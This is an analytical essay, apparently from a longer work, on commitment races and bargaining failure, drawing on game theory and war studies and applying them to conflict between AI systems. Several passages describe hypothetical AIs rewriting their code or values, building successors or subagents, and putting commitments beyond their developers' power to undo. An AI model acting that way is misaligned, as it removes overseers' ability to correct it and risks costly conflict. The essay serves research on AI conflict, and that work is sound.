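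In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky had earlier proposed giving up some value for certain instead of risking conflict. Under his proposal, one accepts a bargain that seems unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the bargain one thinks fair. Suppose I think 12 each is fair, you think 11 for me and 13 for you is fair, and we each get 8 if we fail to agree. If I accepted your proposal, I would encourage others to claim they deserve 13. But I can safely accept 10 for myself and 11 for you. You get less than the 12 I would have given you, so you gain nothing from your idea of fairness, and we both do better than 8.

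In a comment on the essay, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each player what the other considers its fair share. A would then get 1/2, about what it would get against probabilistic refusal, and B would get 1/3 instead of an average of 1/4. The remaining 1/6 of the resource would go unused. Another commenter objected that this gives a player no incentive to be generous, because its idea of fairness affects only the other's payoff. Yudkowsky's version lowers the payoff of a player with a skewed idea of fairness, but wastes slightly more of the resource.

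Yudkowsky admits that his proposal takes each side's idea of a fair point as given. It also requires both sides to adopt the procedure, and DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, explains why one side might not. In his example, an AI called Friendly shares human values and another called Clippy does not. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if they have no procedure for compromise. It also expects Friendly to demand more under the procedure, because the procedure makes the worst conflict impossible. Clippy therefore declines. Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy joins, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded without the procedure, which may be difficult.

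DiGiovanni makes a similar objection to a commitment to ask for a fair share and refuse unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness. He argues that this avoids conflict only if practically all capable agents do the same, or if rivals adjust their demands to the policy. But a rival can refuse to adjust for the same reason the fair-minded agent does, which is that adjusting would make it exploitable. The rival may commit to an unconditional demand because it expects many agents to give in. If it then meets an agent that refuses unfair demands, it is already committed to what turned out to be a bad bet.

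### Bargaining programs

In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, each agent commits to a *bargaining program*, a procedure that determines what it will demand and what it will do if bargaining fails. The program takes information about the rival's program as an input, so agents can make conditional commitments. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise, it might accept no less than half and fight if they disagree.

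Bargaining begins at time *T*, when both agents first know which program the other has chosen. Before *T*, an agent can narrow its options step by step, for instance by ruling out any share below half or by handing its remaining decisions to a successor. It can also take time to think, develop better ways to commit, and open or close the channels through which it would learn about the rival's commitments.

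An agent may protect itself by avoiding news of its rival's commitments. Suppose Alice wants to adopt a sophisticated program but cannot yet commit to it credibly. Bob might commit to a high demand first, hoping she will hear of it and give way. If she can show him that she isn't listening, he has less reason to try. Schelling's buyer gains in the same way by disappearing into the mountains, where he can't be reached. The seller can disappear too, just as Bob can stop listening to Alice.

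The model excludes two familiar explanations for war by assuming that all commitments are fully credible and that neither agent has private information, such as secret knowledge of its own strength. DiGiovanni doesn't deny that both would matter in practice. But if these agents still make incompatible demands, neither bluffing nor broken promises can be the reason. The model also leaves out reputation, because only two agents interact at a time, and it doesn't represent the choices of the AIs' developers. It doesn't require the agents to commit simultaneously or to predict each other correctly.

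### Three ways to avoid a clash

In *Taboo "equilibrium"* (2026), DiGiovanni considers how such agents might make their demands match. Bob could look at Alice's program before choosing his own, perhaps through a copy kept on a server that both trust. Once he knows what she will demand of different programs, he can choose one whose demand is compatible with hers.

But Alice's program can treat Bob differently depending on whether he has looked. If he looks, he probably means to adapt to what he finds, which suggests that he will concede. So Alice has an incentive to add a clause that demands more from anyone who looked before committing. If she can't write such a clause, she can get the same effect by watching the server and locking in a high demand as soon as Bob uses it. Bob can't check for the clause without looking, and looking triggers it.

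Suppose Bob expects to get 20% of the resource if he looks. If he commits blindly to demanding half, he gets half if Alice's program accepts and nothing if they fight. Committing blindly is better for him if he thinks the chance of acceptance is above 40%. If he expected to get 40% after looking, he would have to think that chance was above 80%. The more harshly Bob expects Alice to treat those who look, the greater the risk of war he will accept to avoid looking.

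Alternatively, Bob could choose blindly but pick a program that backs down when necessary. It would start with an ordinary demand and ask for less if this clashes with Alice's. Alice again has an incentive to exploit this, by adding a clause that demands more from any program that backs down after a clash. The flexible agents in the experiments by Stastny and colleagues had the same weakness, as they drifted to whatever standard a stubborn partner insisted on. Bob may therefore prefer a program that does not back down, if he is willing to risk conflict. Renegotiation programs avoid this problem by changing their behaviour only towards rivals that have not raised their demands in response.

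The remaining way to avoid incompatible demands depends on the parties reasoning alike. Under some theories of decision-making, an agent should consider what its choice implies about the choices of others who reason as it does, even if it cannot influence them. Philosophers and AI researchers call these theories *acausal*. If Alice and Bob think enough alike, Bob can conclude that if he decides to make a fair demand, Alice will too, and neither has to look at the other's program.

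DiGiovanni replies that two agents can accept the same theory of decision-making and still reach their decisions differently. They may have different evidence, notice different evidence about other agents, model the situation differently, or take different shortcuts when an exact calculation is too hard. They may also judge fairness differently. If one follows Nash's rule and the other follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, both may decide to demand what they consider fair, each correctly expecting the other to do so, and still make demands that add up to 7/6.

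Competition won't necessarily weed out all but one way of bargaining because, as DiGiovanni argued in his 2023 essay, the best way depends on whom an agent bargains with. An AI that has mostly dealt with rivals who give in easily will find that high demands work, while one that has mostly dealt with stubborn rivals will learn to be cautious. Both may be highly capable and well adapted to the rivals they have faced.

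He argues that none of the three escapes is guaranteed, because an agent may expect its rival to exploit attempts to accommodate it. He rejects the stronger claims that clashes are inevitable and that it is rational to risk a costly conflict.

He also warns against concluding that bargainers should generally avoid learning about each other. If Bob acts as though he moves first, as some people describe him, he might ignore every offer from Alice, including one that could only help him. DiGiovanni thinks we need a specific reason to believe that Bob would lose by responding to a given piece of information. In the first two escapes, the reason is that accommodation invites higher demands, but that may not be true of other ways of responding.

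### Would capable agents be so foolish?

Kokotajlo argues that even very intelligent agents may fail to avoid an outcome they both dislike, because they may have to commit before they are wise enough. He agreed with Yudkowsky that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle these situations safely, but he was less confident that people would build such agents. Standard theories of rational choice tell an agent to make the best response to what others do. Developers might build an AI around one of these theories, or a young AI might pick one up from its surroundings. Such an agent would accept the $4 that Yudkowsky sometimes refuses.

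DiGiovanni argues that even a well-considered commitment can lead to conflict. Both sides will regret a war once it happens, but taking the risk was not necessarily a mistake, especially for a side that cared little about the costs of conflict or was very confident that its rival would yield.

Whether greater ability helps also depends on the kind of problem the agents face. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and each can commit to cooperating on condition that the other does too. Greater ability helps them find and carry out this solution. In a bargaining problem, the agents disagree about which solution to carry out. Each may use any new ability to pursue the one it prefers, so making both more capable does not necessarily bring their demands closer together.

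Greater ability might well correct the AI's error in Kokotajlo's example. An AI that would commit to Nash's rule only because it never thought of the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule could leave room in its commitment for ideas it hasn't yet considered. DiGiovanni discusses agents that do this by acting on the policy a wiser version of their past self would have chosen. He accepts that this might prevent commitments made through oversight, provided the agents can really act this way and convince others that they will.

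Capable agents may still choose not to respond to each other's demands because they expect responding to leave them worse off. That puts them back in a simultaneous game of Chicken, where their expectations of each other may not match. So the objection that intelligent AIs would avoid the conflict is strong if the conflict depends on their overlooking a rule of fairness, but much weaker if they know both rules and each commits without waiting to learn which one the other will use.

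*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 essay about artificial superintelligence, tried to show that a capable agent could escape this too, by refusing to simulate its rival until it had made its own commitment and so remaining free of the rival's influence. Within days, the writer reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might at least keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

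DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and he doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm. Fair demands are less risky because a wider range of agents will accept them, and he notes that evolution tends to favour symmetrical ideas of fairness. But he argues that people who share his optimism often rely on flawed arguments, which imply that conflict between capable agents is practically impossible. AIs may also become powerful enough to get into dangerous disputes well before they become excellent bargainers.

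### Why they may not reach an equilibrium

A more technical form of the objection is that rational agents will play a Nash equilibrium. Some equilibria involve conflict, and DiGiovanni questions whether we should expect an equilibrium at all. In an equilibrium, each agent responds as well as it can to the other's actual program, which ordinarily requires a good idea of what that program is. The program is hard to guess because the range of possibilities is enormous, and an agent that expects its rival to punish it for looking has a reason not to look.

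DiGiovanni argues that Bob's past behaviour may be a poor guide to his program, despite theorems about players who learn to predict each other over many rounds of a game and so approach an equilibrium. Bob based his past decisions on beliefs about other agents that he has since revised. The stakes may also have been much lower, and an authority may have kept order. Alice has to extrapolate from those cases to an unprecedented one, and reasonable agents could do this in different ways.

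She could also imagine herself in Bob's place and ask what she would do, but this works only if there is a single reasonable choice. DiGiovanni quotes the game theorist David Pearce, who pointed out in 1984 that arguments of this kind assume there is one. DiGiovanni thinks it more realistic to picture several clusters of rational agents. Agents in the same cluster think alike and can predict each other well, but an agent from another cluster may surprise them without being any less rational.

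He also doesn't accept that experience supports the assumption. People often depart from equilibrium even in games with few options, and AIs choosing among conditional commitments would have far more. A variant called Bayesian Nash equilibrium allows players to be uncertain about each other's private information, such as how much they value the resource. But it still assumes that each knows how the other's strategy depends on that information, so it doesn't capture uncertainty about which program the other has chosen.

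DiGiovanni proposes treating each agent as an individual decision-maker who is uncertain about its rival, just as it is about other parts of the world. One then asks what the agent might believe about the rival and why, and what it would do given those beliefs. For example, an agent may expect a certain demand because it stands out as a natural meeting point, or because competition favours agents with that expectation.

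Dropping the assumption that rivals play an equilibrium does not always make war look more likely. In the earlier example of two rivals who can each commit to demanding 60%, war was certain when each thought the other had a 10% chance of committing. If each thinks that chance is 30% and war is worth nothing, both do better by waiting, and there is no war. A modest difference in their beliefs decides whether they fight, and being intelligent does not settle which belief they should start with.

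## What makes a demand impossible to withdraw

Two rivals who each demand 60% of a resource can still avoid a fight if one of them comes down to 40%. Whether either will do so depends on the penalty for backing down. Suppose, as before, that a fight would leave each side as well off as having 20% of the resource. If the penalty is worth 5% of the resource, a side that backs down ends up with 35%, which beats fighting. If the penalty is worth 25%, it ends up with only 15% and would rather fight. Even a small penalty can lead both sides to hold out for a while, because each would prefer that the other bear it.

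### Schelling's devices and how to undo them

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing themselves. They rely on makeshift devices, most of which still let them back out.

A buyer might bet a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. The seller can then offer the third party, say, $200 to cancel the bet. If the third party refuses, the seller will accept $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. The third party should therefore take the $200, which frees the buyer to pay up to $20,000 again. Because the bet only moves money between people, the bargaining range is as wide as it was at the start once everyone involved joins the talks. The bet is harder to cancel if the third party is expensive to reach, or if the buyer has bet with so many people that the seller cannot afford to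 deal with them all. Schelling also imagined institutions that would specialise in holding such contracts and whose business would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating.

A buyer can instead send an agent with fixed instructions. If a board of directors has authorised its agent to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, the agent cannot offer more. A government is bound in the same way when it negotiates under a law that its legislature will not reconvene in time to change. The commitment depends on distance and deadlines, so a board that can meet by telephone loses it. Some agents are also tougher than the people they represent because they have other business to protect. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, since it must protect its reputation in later accident cases. But an employee whose pay depends on reaching a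 deal, whatever its terms, will be softer than his employer.

Public opinion can bind negotiators to a demand, as a contract would. Before wage talks, union officials may tell their members that the company can easily pay $2 an hour and that any negotiator who gets much less is incompetent. The officials then cannot settle for $1.60 without losing control of the members or losing their jobs. If they have misjudged how much the company will pay, their claims will have caused a strike they can no longer prevent.

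A public can hold its negotiators to a demand only if it sees both the opening demand and the final terms. A party without a public of its own may therefore try to keep the other's public from following the talks, and if both parties fear a stalemate, they may agree to negotiate in secret. Changing the issue under negotiation can also make it easier to back down. Dutta cites the talks between Canada and the United States from 1985 to 1988 over the waters of the Canadian Arctic archipelago. Canada had publicly claimed sovereignty over the waters, so Canadians saw the dispute as a challenge to that sovereignty, which left their negotiators little room to compromise. In a later round, the negotiators avoided the question of sovereignty. This was in effect a retreat, but it met less resistance at home.

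A bargainer can also stake its reputation with others. A union that deals with many companies can argue that conceding to one would badly weaken its position with the rest, while a company that deals with only one union cannot argue this. The other side can weaken this commitment by making the outcome hard to compare with the original demand, such as by offering fringe benefits that have no clear equivalent in wages.

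People often tie a demand to a principle, because it is easier to look immovable about profit sharing that happens to yield $2.07½ an hour than about the figure itself. The principle makes retreat more embarrassing, but it can also provide an excuse for it. If "productivity" has several meanings, the other side can argue that a lower figure satisfies the principle just as well. Schelling calls this casuistry, and notes that someone who has decided to concede may welcome it. The side offering the excuse must then not treat the concession as a victory, or the other may not concede after all.

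Once two demands have clashed, both parties would like to undo their commitments, but each way of doing so leads to different terms, so they must bargain again over who backs down and how far. They also need a way out that preserves their reputations, and they may fail to find one even though both want to. An escape clause written in advance would make this easier, but a rival who can see it will take the commitment much less seriously and may demand more.

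### When backing down has a price

In his 2023 model, Dutta makes the cost of retreat explicit. Each round of bargaining goes as follows.

1. Both sides announce a demand at the same time. If the demands fit, each side gets what it asked for and the game ends.
2. If the demands add up to more than the pie, each side decides, again at the same time, whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer.
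3. A side that accepts gets whatever the other's demand leaves and pays a penalty that grows with the size of the concession. In the simplest version, the penalty is *k* times the overlap between the two demands.
4. If both stick, they make new demands in the next round. Because they are impatient, the same share is then worth less to them.

Suppose one side demands 70%, the other demands 60%, and *k* is 0.5. The overlap is 30%, so the penalty for accepting the other side's demand is 15%. The first side would be left with 25% if it accepted, and the second with 15%.

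In equilibrium, neither side incurs this penalty for backing down. A side that could foresee having to accept 40% would have asked for 40% at the start and avoided the penalty. Each round therefore ends either with demands that add up to exactly 100% or with a clash in which both sides hold to their demands.

Endless deadlock is not an equilibrium, because either side can break it by asking for very little. Suppose both sides keep demanding everything and *k* is 4. If one side asks for only 15%, the other can accept the remaining 85%, minus a penalty of four times 15%, or 60%, which leaves it with 25%. That is better than getting nothing forever, so it accepts, and the first side gets 15%.

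The same move limits how long a temporary deadlock can last. Suppose both sides demand everything for several rounds and expect to split the pie evenly afterwards. Let *v* be the value to each side of waiting for that split, discounted for impatience. A side that asks for *x* now will get it if 1 − *x* − *kx* is more than *v*, and it will want to ask if *x* is more than *v*. Some *x* meets both conditions whenever *v* is less than 1/(2 + *k*), so the deadlock can last only as long as waiting is worth at least 1/(2 + *k*) to each side.

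The table shows the longest possible delay if each round of waiting reduces the value of a share by 10% and a side's demands can change over time but do not depend on either side's earlier demands.

| Cost of conceding, *k* | Least that waiting can be worth to each side | Longest delay before an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% of the pie | 3 rounds |
| 4 | 17% | 10 rounds |
| 20 | 4.5% | 22 rounds |
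| 100 | 1% | 37 rounds |

The more damaging it is to retreat, the longer and more wasteful the deadlock can be. If retreat is impossible, the deadlock can last forever, with each side demanding everything in every round because the other does.

Dutta also considers negotiators who know each other well enough to avoid any course of play when both would prefer another. They agree without delay, and a higher cost of retreat narrows the range of terms they can agree on. If they are equally patient and face the same cost, each gets between a third and two-thirds of the pie when *k* is 1, and between 44% and 56% when *k* is 4.

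In this model, a government is penalized for openly giving in during a round of talks, but not for returning months later with a lower demand. Dutta justifies this by arguing that voters notice an explicit concession more easily than a new position, as the Canadian case suggests. His bargainers can always return with a new demand, unlike a party whose demand is permanently fixed.

### When nobody knows who can retreat

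In Dutta's 2023 model, the players know exactly how much each would lose by backing down. In Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), as Dutta's 2011 paper describes it, each player learns its own loss from backing down only after making its demand, and must decide whether to yield without knowing the other's. Crawford found that peaceful equilibria typically exist when a large loss is likely, but that every equilibrium carries some risk of impasse when a large loss is unlikely enough.

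A player who thinks its rival will probably be free to yield has good reason to overreach. Dutta shows this in a simpler version of the model. With probability *q*, a player is stuck because the penalty for backing down exceeds the value of the whole pie. Otherwise it is free to back down without penalty. There is always an equilibrium in which both players demand (1 + *q*)/2 of the pie. If only one is stuck, the other yields. If both are free, both yield and they split the pie evenly. If both are stuck, with probability *q*², neither gets anything. When *q* is 30%, for example, each demands 65% and the chance of impasse is 9%. Neither asks for more, because a rival offered less than 35% would stick to its demand even when free to yield. For any *q* below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of impasse.

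The result depends on the penalty for withdrawing a demand being either zero or prohibitive. Dutta also lets the penalty take any value in between, and supposes that both players face the same penalty and learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to yield. The risk of impasse then disappears because overreaching no longer benefits a player. If one player has asked for substantially more than the other, either the penalty is so high that both stick to their demands, or the player who asked for more gives way. If the players' penalties are unrelated, impasse still disappears as long as high penalties are likely enough. The size of a demand has much less influence on who yields when the penalty must be zero or prohibitive than when it can fall in between.

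### Commitments that wear off

A party that cannot withdraw a demand now may be able to later. In *Tough negotiations*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) studied commitments that last until they lapse at random, after which a negotiator can make a new one. Both sides first commit to incompatible offers, then wait until one side's commitment lapses and they agree, which economists call a war of attrition. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster. On average, a negotiator gets more if it is more patient, more firmly committed or less averse to risk.

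How long rivals wait to agree depends on how durable their commitments are. Suppose each of two commitments has a 10% chance of lapsing every month. On average, it takes about five months for one of them to lapse. At 1%, it takes about 50 months, and at 0.1%, over 40 years. The rivals would eventually agree in all three cases, but few could survive 40 years of war first.

As in their 2008 model, the strength of a commitment does not depend on the size of the demands. Dutta regards this as the critical difference from his own approach.

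In Pei's 2025 model, every commitment expires at the end of the period, so a clash destroys only that period's surplus and leaves the last agreement in place as the status quo. Clashes can then be rare and do little damage. Suppose that a player values a share at its square root, that committing lowers a player's payoff by 1% of the value of the whole pie, and that a payoff next period is worth 99% of the same payoff now. Pei's equations then give an equilibrium in which players who start from an even split commit to half in about 97.6% of periods, stay flexible in about 2.4%, and claim everything roughly once in 7,000 periods. While the even split remains the status quo, they clash about once in 3,600 periods.

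### What could bind an AI system

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo writes that devastating commitments are much more feasible for an AGI, which can "just alter the code". His example is the grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until the other side defects once and then punishing it forever. People struggle to carry out such a policy, but a program does whatever its code specifies.

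Schelling's side bet was weak because somebody could cancel it, and altered code has a similar weakness. An AI that can rewrite its code to insist on 60% can presumably rewrite it again to accept 40%, unless the first change also removed its ability or desire to do so. A change of values might remove the desire, because an agent that has come to care about getting 60% as an end in itself has no wish to return to its former values. Such an agent resembles the truly obstinate man, who Schelling says has an advantage over a sophisticated negotiator trying to seem obstinate.

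But if the AI's developers keep a copy of the earlier version or can retrain the current one, they are in the same position as the third party to the bet. A rival can ask them to undo the change, so the AI's commitment holds only as long as they refuse.

The rival also has to know about the change, which means seeing the code and confirming that this version controls the resource. In a system built on a neural network, much of the behaviour depends on a vast number of learned values, and an outsider can't tell what the system will demand just by seeing these values. An AI might therefore firmly bind itself to a demand and still fail to convince anyone that it has.

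The Center on Long-Term Risk agenda describes two AIs that build successors. Building a successor is like sending an agent with fixed instructions, because the commitment holds only if the builder cannot change the instructions in time. An AI that can still shut down its successor can still retreat, but giving up that power may leave it no way to correct a mistake.

Instead of a full successor, an AI could use an auditable subagent, a simple program that only negotiates and that the rival can inspect. This would make the demand easier to verify. But if the AI keeps control of the resource, it can discard the subagent and negotiate directly. To bind the AI, the subagent would need control over the resource or the weapons used to defend it.

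Some tools for fixing a demand in advance already exist. A company can give a software agent a fixed price limit. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, can put money beyond its owner's control under rules that others can read. The tit-for-tat agents trained by Stastny and colleagues held to a fixed standard of fairness, but their designers chose that standard and could replace it. The AI in Kokotajlo's argument instead decides to bind itself, convinces its rivals that it has done so, and leaves nobody able to reverse the decision. Such an AI is still conjecture, as are the successors in the Center on Long-Term Risk agenda.

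### The objection from human experience

Most disputes between people do not end in disaster. In American state courts, for example, people filed about 20 million cases in 2000, and only 3–4% went to trial (figures cited in Miettinen et al., 2019). If human bargainers usually avoid disaster, AI systems might too.

These litigants could settle at any point before the verdict, and if they did not, a court decided the matter. The low rate of trials therefore shows that people usually reach agreement when they can easily back down and a court limits the consequences of failing to agree. It is much weaker evidence about parties that cannot back down and have no court above them.

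Kokotajlo uses this difference in his first reply to the objection. He gives the example of Inigo Montoya, the swordsman in *The Princess Bride* who devotes his life to avenging his father. Even a fictional character could not make such a commitment at will, and did so only after his father was murdered. Kokotajlo also describes a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks the reader to imagine how badly this would have gone if she could have made any commitment she liked. On this view, people have often escaped ruin because they were bad at binding themselves, and an AI that was good at it would lose this protection.

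The human record does not settle whether better means of commitment would make clashes more frequent, and models disagree. In Crawford's model, players cannot avoid a risk of impasse when commitments are unlikely to hold, but typically can when commitments are likely to hold. In the 2008 model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, conflict becomes more likely as commitments become more reliable, as long as they sometimes fail. The theory more clearly suggests that clashes would be worse once they happened, since firmer commitments allow longer deadlocks.

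Kokotajlo's second reply is that AI systems could make their commitments credible more easily. This would strengthen the motive to commit first, but it would also make accidents less likely if a rival learned of the commitment in time to yield instead of making its own. The danger is greatest when parties can make commitments faster than their rivals can verify them.

He also expects fear of retaliation and concern for reputation to restrain some AIs less than they restrain people. The point about retaliation applies mainly to threats. Concern for reputation discourages people from giving in as well as from bullying. Schelling's union, for example, stands firm in one negotiation because it has others to think about. An AI with no reputation to protect would risk less by making an outrageous demand, but it would also lose less by dropping one, so the effect on incompatible demands could go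 either way.

Kokotajlo's remaining reply is that people sometimes fight ruinous conflicts, especially where no higher authority governs them. This reply requires the fewest assumptions about AI. Miettinen et al. cite an estimate of more than 10 million battle casualties since the Second World War. States have only the makeshift devices that Schelling described, and they have still failed to settle some disputes peacefully. If AI systems had to deal with each other without courts or police, wars between states would be a better guide than lawsuits. But a casualty count does not show how many of those wars began with demands that neither side could withdraw.

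## How a failed bargain over territory, compute or space becomes war

War is costly, so both sides would be better off reaching the same result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon called this the central puzzle about war. An explanation has to show what kept the two sides from reaching a settlement they both preferred to fighting, not just that a state expected to gain from war.

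Suppose two states contest a resource worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and fighting inflicts losses worth 0.2 on each side. On average, war is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each more than 0.3. The bargaining range for either side's share therefore runs from 0.3 to 0.7. More generally, if side 1 would win with probability *p* and war would inflict losses of *c*₁ and *c*₂ on the two sides, both prefer peace whenever side 1's share is between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂. The width of this range equals the two sides' combined losses, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

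Suppose that, as in the opening case, each side has committed to accepting no less than 0.6. Each would rather accept 0.4 than fight and end up with 0.3 on average, but their commitments rule that out, so they fight and lose a combined 0.4 by doing so.

Fearon describes a case where the arithmetic looks similar. If each state is certain it would win, each values war at 0.8, and no split can satisfy both. But at least one of them must be wrong, and an honest exchange of information would show them that a deal exists. Two sides that have each committed to demanding 0.6 may already agree about the odds and the costs, in which case exchanging information would not help.

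### Clashing demands and other explanations for war

Fearon identifies three reasons why rational states might fail to settle, one of which is private information. Each state knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and may gain by misrepresenting them. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, set out the standard model, in which one side makes a single offer and a refusal means war. Suppose the disputed resource is worth 1 and each side has an even chance of winning it in a war. The side making the offer would suffer losses of 0.2 from fighting, and doesn't know whether its rival's losses would be 0.1 or 0.3. It can safely demand 0.6, because even a rival facing losses of only 0.1 would accept the remaining 0.4. If it demands 0.8, only a rival facing losses of 0.3 will accept. The larger demand yields more on average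 if the chance of facing that weaker rival is above 60%. At 70%, it yields an average of 0.65, with a 30% risk of war.

Asking the rival about its costs doesn't help, because a weak rival would claim to be tough. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Fearon points out that Japan could not simply correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe its claims, and explaining how it planned to win might have ruined the plan.

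States can also fight because they cannot bind themselves to keep the peace. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state attacks now because it expects its rival to demand more once the rival is stronger. The rival would gladly promise restraint, but nothing would hold it to that promise. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*. The name is confusing here because it refers to having too little power to commit, and states with clashing demands have the opposite problem. If the rising state could bind itself to restraint, the declining state would have no reason to launch a preventive war. Fearon adds that the declining state could also avoid the war if it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept larger demands. But if the rising state can bind itself to making those demands, the two states are again headed for war.

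Fearon's remaining explanation is that rivals cannot compromise over some goods. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. He finds this explanation the least convincing, because states can usually pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by allocating construction contracts by lottery.

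Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that disputes over indivisible goods are also commitment problems. In the example above, a fair lottery for the whole resource is worth 0.5 to each side, compared with 0.3 for war. But the loser gets nothing and can still attack for an expected 0.3. If both sides could commit to honouring the result, they would avoid war. However, each side could then also commit in advance to refusing any lottery that gave it less than a 60% chance of winning.

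Clashing demands are closer to a possibility that Powell mentions in a footnote and credits to Fearon, which is that some games have several equilibria and the players fight in some of them. Powell considers this a weak explanation for war unless someone can explain why states would end up in a violent equilibrium when they would all prefer a peaceful one. His objection works well for games in which both players agree on the best outcome, but in a bargaining problem they disagree about which outcome is best. The players may also fail to reach any equilibrium, as DiGiovanni argues.

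### When failed talks lead to fighting

If a buyer and a seller can't agree on the price of a house, they drop the deal. Rivals who can't agree on how to divide a resource can often do the same. Whether they fight depends on what each would have if it did nothing, which depends on who already holds the resource.

In Powell's simplest model, one state makes an offer, and if the other turns it down, the first can attack or leave things as they are. Suppose each side holds half of the resource and has bound itself to accept no less than 0.6. They cannot agree, but neither has a reason to attack, because each has 0.5 and war is worth only 0.3. If one side instead holds only 0.2, it would rather fight than keep that share. Its rival could offer it 0.4 and still keep the 0.6 it is committed to, but the poorer side has bound itself to refuse.

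A party can therefore commit to refusing small shares without committing to attack. Some parties make both commitments, as agents in DiGiovanni's model can. Violence can also begin without a commitment to attack if nobody holds the resource yet. If both sides send forces to occupy 60% of an empty territory, starting from opposite ends, the forces will meet in the middle fifth, which both sides have committed to taking.

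Even when both sides could accept the status quo, waiting may not be safe. Suppose that whoever strikes first wins 60% of the time instead of 50%, and that each side loses 0.2 by fighting. A surprise attack is then worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A peaceful split must give each side at least that much, which narrows the range of workable splits to between 0.4 and 0.6. If the side that strikes first wins more than 70% of the time, no split is safe from attack. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been this large, and thinks they mostly make other causes of war more dangerous by narrowing the range.

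Time can also favour one side. In Powell's treatment of preventive war, a state that cares enough about the future will attack before its rival grows stronger if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where *d* is the fraction of the resource's value that war destroys and Δ is the expected rise in the rival's chance of winning. If war destroys 10% of the value, an expected shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If war destroys 40%, the shift has to exceed 67 points, which is impossible when the odds start out even. So waiting is more dangerous when war is cheap. Powell adds that deterring an attack costs money every year, and that a state may prefer one war to paying this bill forever.

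Fey and colleagues modelled what happens when a side whose offer has failed can make another instead of fighting. Agreement may take longer, because delay weakens the other side's position by postponing its option of going to war. As the parties lose less by waiting, however, their behaviour approaches that in the single-offer model, including its risk of war. The players in this model are uncertain about each other but have not committed themselves to demands. When parties have done so, another round of talks helps only if at least one commitment has lapsed by then.

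In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges considers whether AI systems could fight a limited war and then resume bargaining. He replies that highly destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments might prevent them from reaching a later bargain. His example is a territorial dispute between two players with different ideas of a fair division.

How much of this applies depends on the resource. The comparison below is rough, and its entries for compute and space are partly conjecture.

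| | Territory | Compute | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the parties divide it? | Usually, but they may treat symbolic places as indivisible | Yes, but they cannot easily share a decisive lead in AI | Yes, on paper |
| How easily can one side seize it? | It depends on terrain and on who is already there | Disabling a data centre is probably easier than capturing it intact | Easily while it is empty; nobody knows about settled systems |
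| What would fighting destroy? | Lives and buildings, but seldom the land itself | Much of the resource | Unknown |
| Will there be a second bargain? | Usually, if both states survive | Perhaps not, if one side gains a decisive lead | Perhaps not for a very long time |

### Territory

States can divide land, and Fearon notes that princes often bought, sold and partitioned it before the age of nationalism. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Such deals are harder now, partly because a modern public may punish leaders who give up national territory.

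In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), Goddard argues that whether territory appears indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims to it. They choose their arguments to gain an advantage in negotiations, but the arguments also affect who will support them and which rival claims they can accept as legitimate. In *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy*, she describes how rhetoric can lock the parties into positions, so that they come to the talks with incompatible claims. This can happen even if neither side is racing to commit first, because each may lose its room for compromise as a side effect of trying to win support at home.

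But a refusal to give up even a little land doesn't show that a state is locked in. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, and the Winter War followed. Fearon explains that the Finns did not trust Stalin to stop there, since the islands would have made it easier for him to press for more. They may have been free to concede but judged that conceding was dangerous. This is the usual commitment problem, made worse because land can itself be a source of military power.

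### The Falkland Islands, 1982

In April 1982, Argentina's ruling junta seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic with about 1,800 inhabitants. In *Why Wars Don't Always End with Negotiations*, the historian Lawrence Freedman describes the attempts to settle the dispute before British forces arrived. He writes that if any war was going to end in a negotiated deal, it was this one. The land had little obvious value, the British fleet needed weeks to get there, and both governments cooperated with powerful mediators.

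Britain and Argentina had incompatible demands over the Falkland Islands. Argentina's junta would discuss how Britain would transfer sovereignty, but not whether it would. Britain had promised in 1968 not to transfer the islands against the wishes of their inhabitants, who did not want to live under a military dictatorship.

Public opinion made it harder for both governments to back down. The junta had expected the invasion to lead to talks, but found that taking the islands was the most popular thing it had ever done. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, might have had to resign if she had lost the islands. The US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, proposed that both sides withdraw their forces and set up an interim administration while they negotiated the islands' future. Thatcher called the draft a "conditional surrender" and was prepared to resign rather than accept it.

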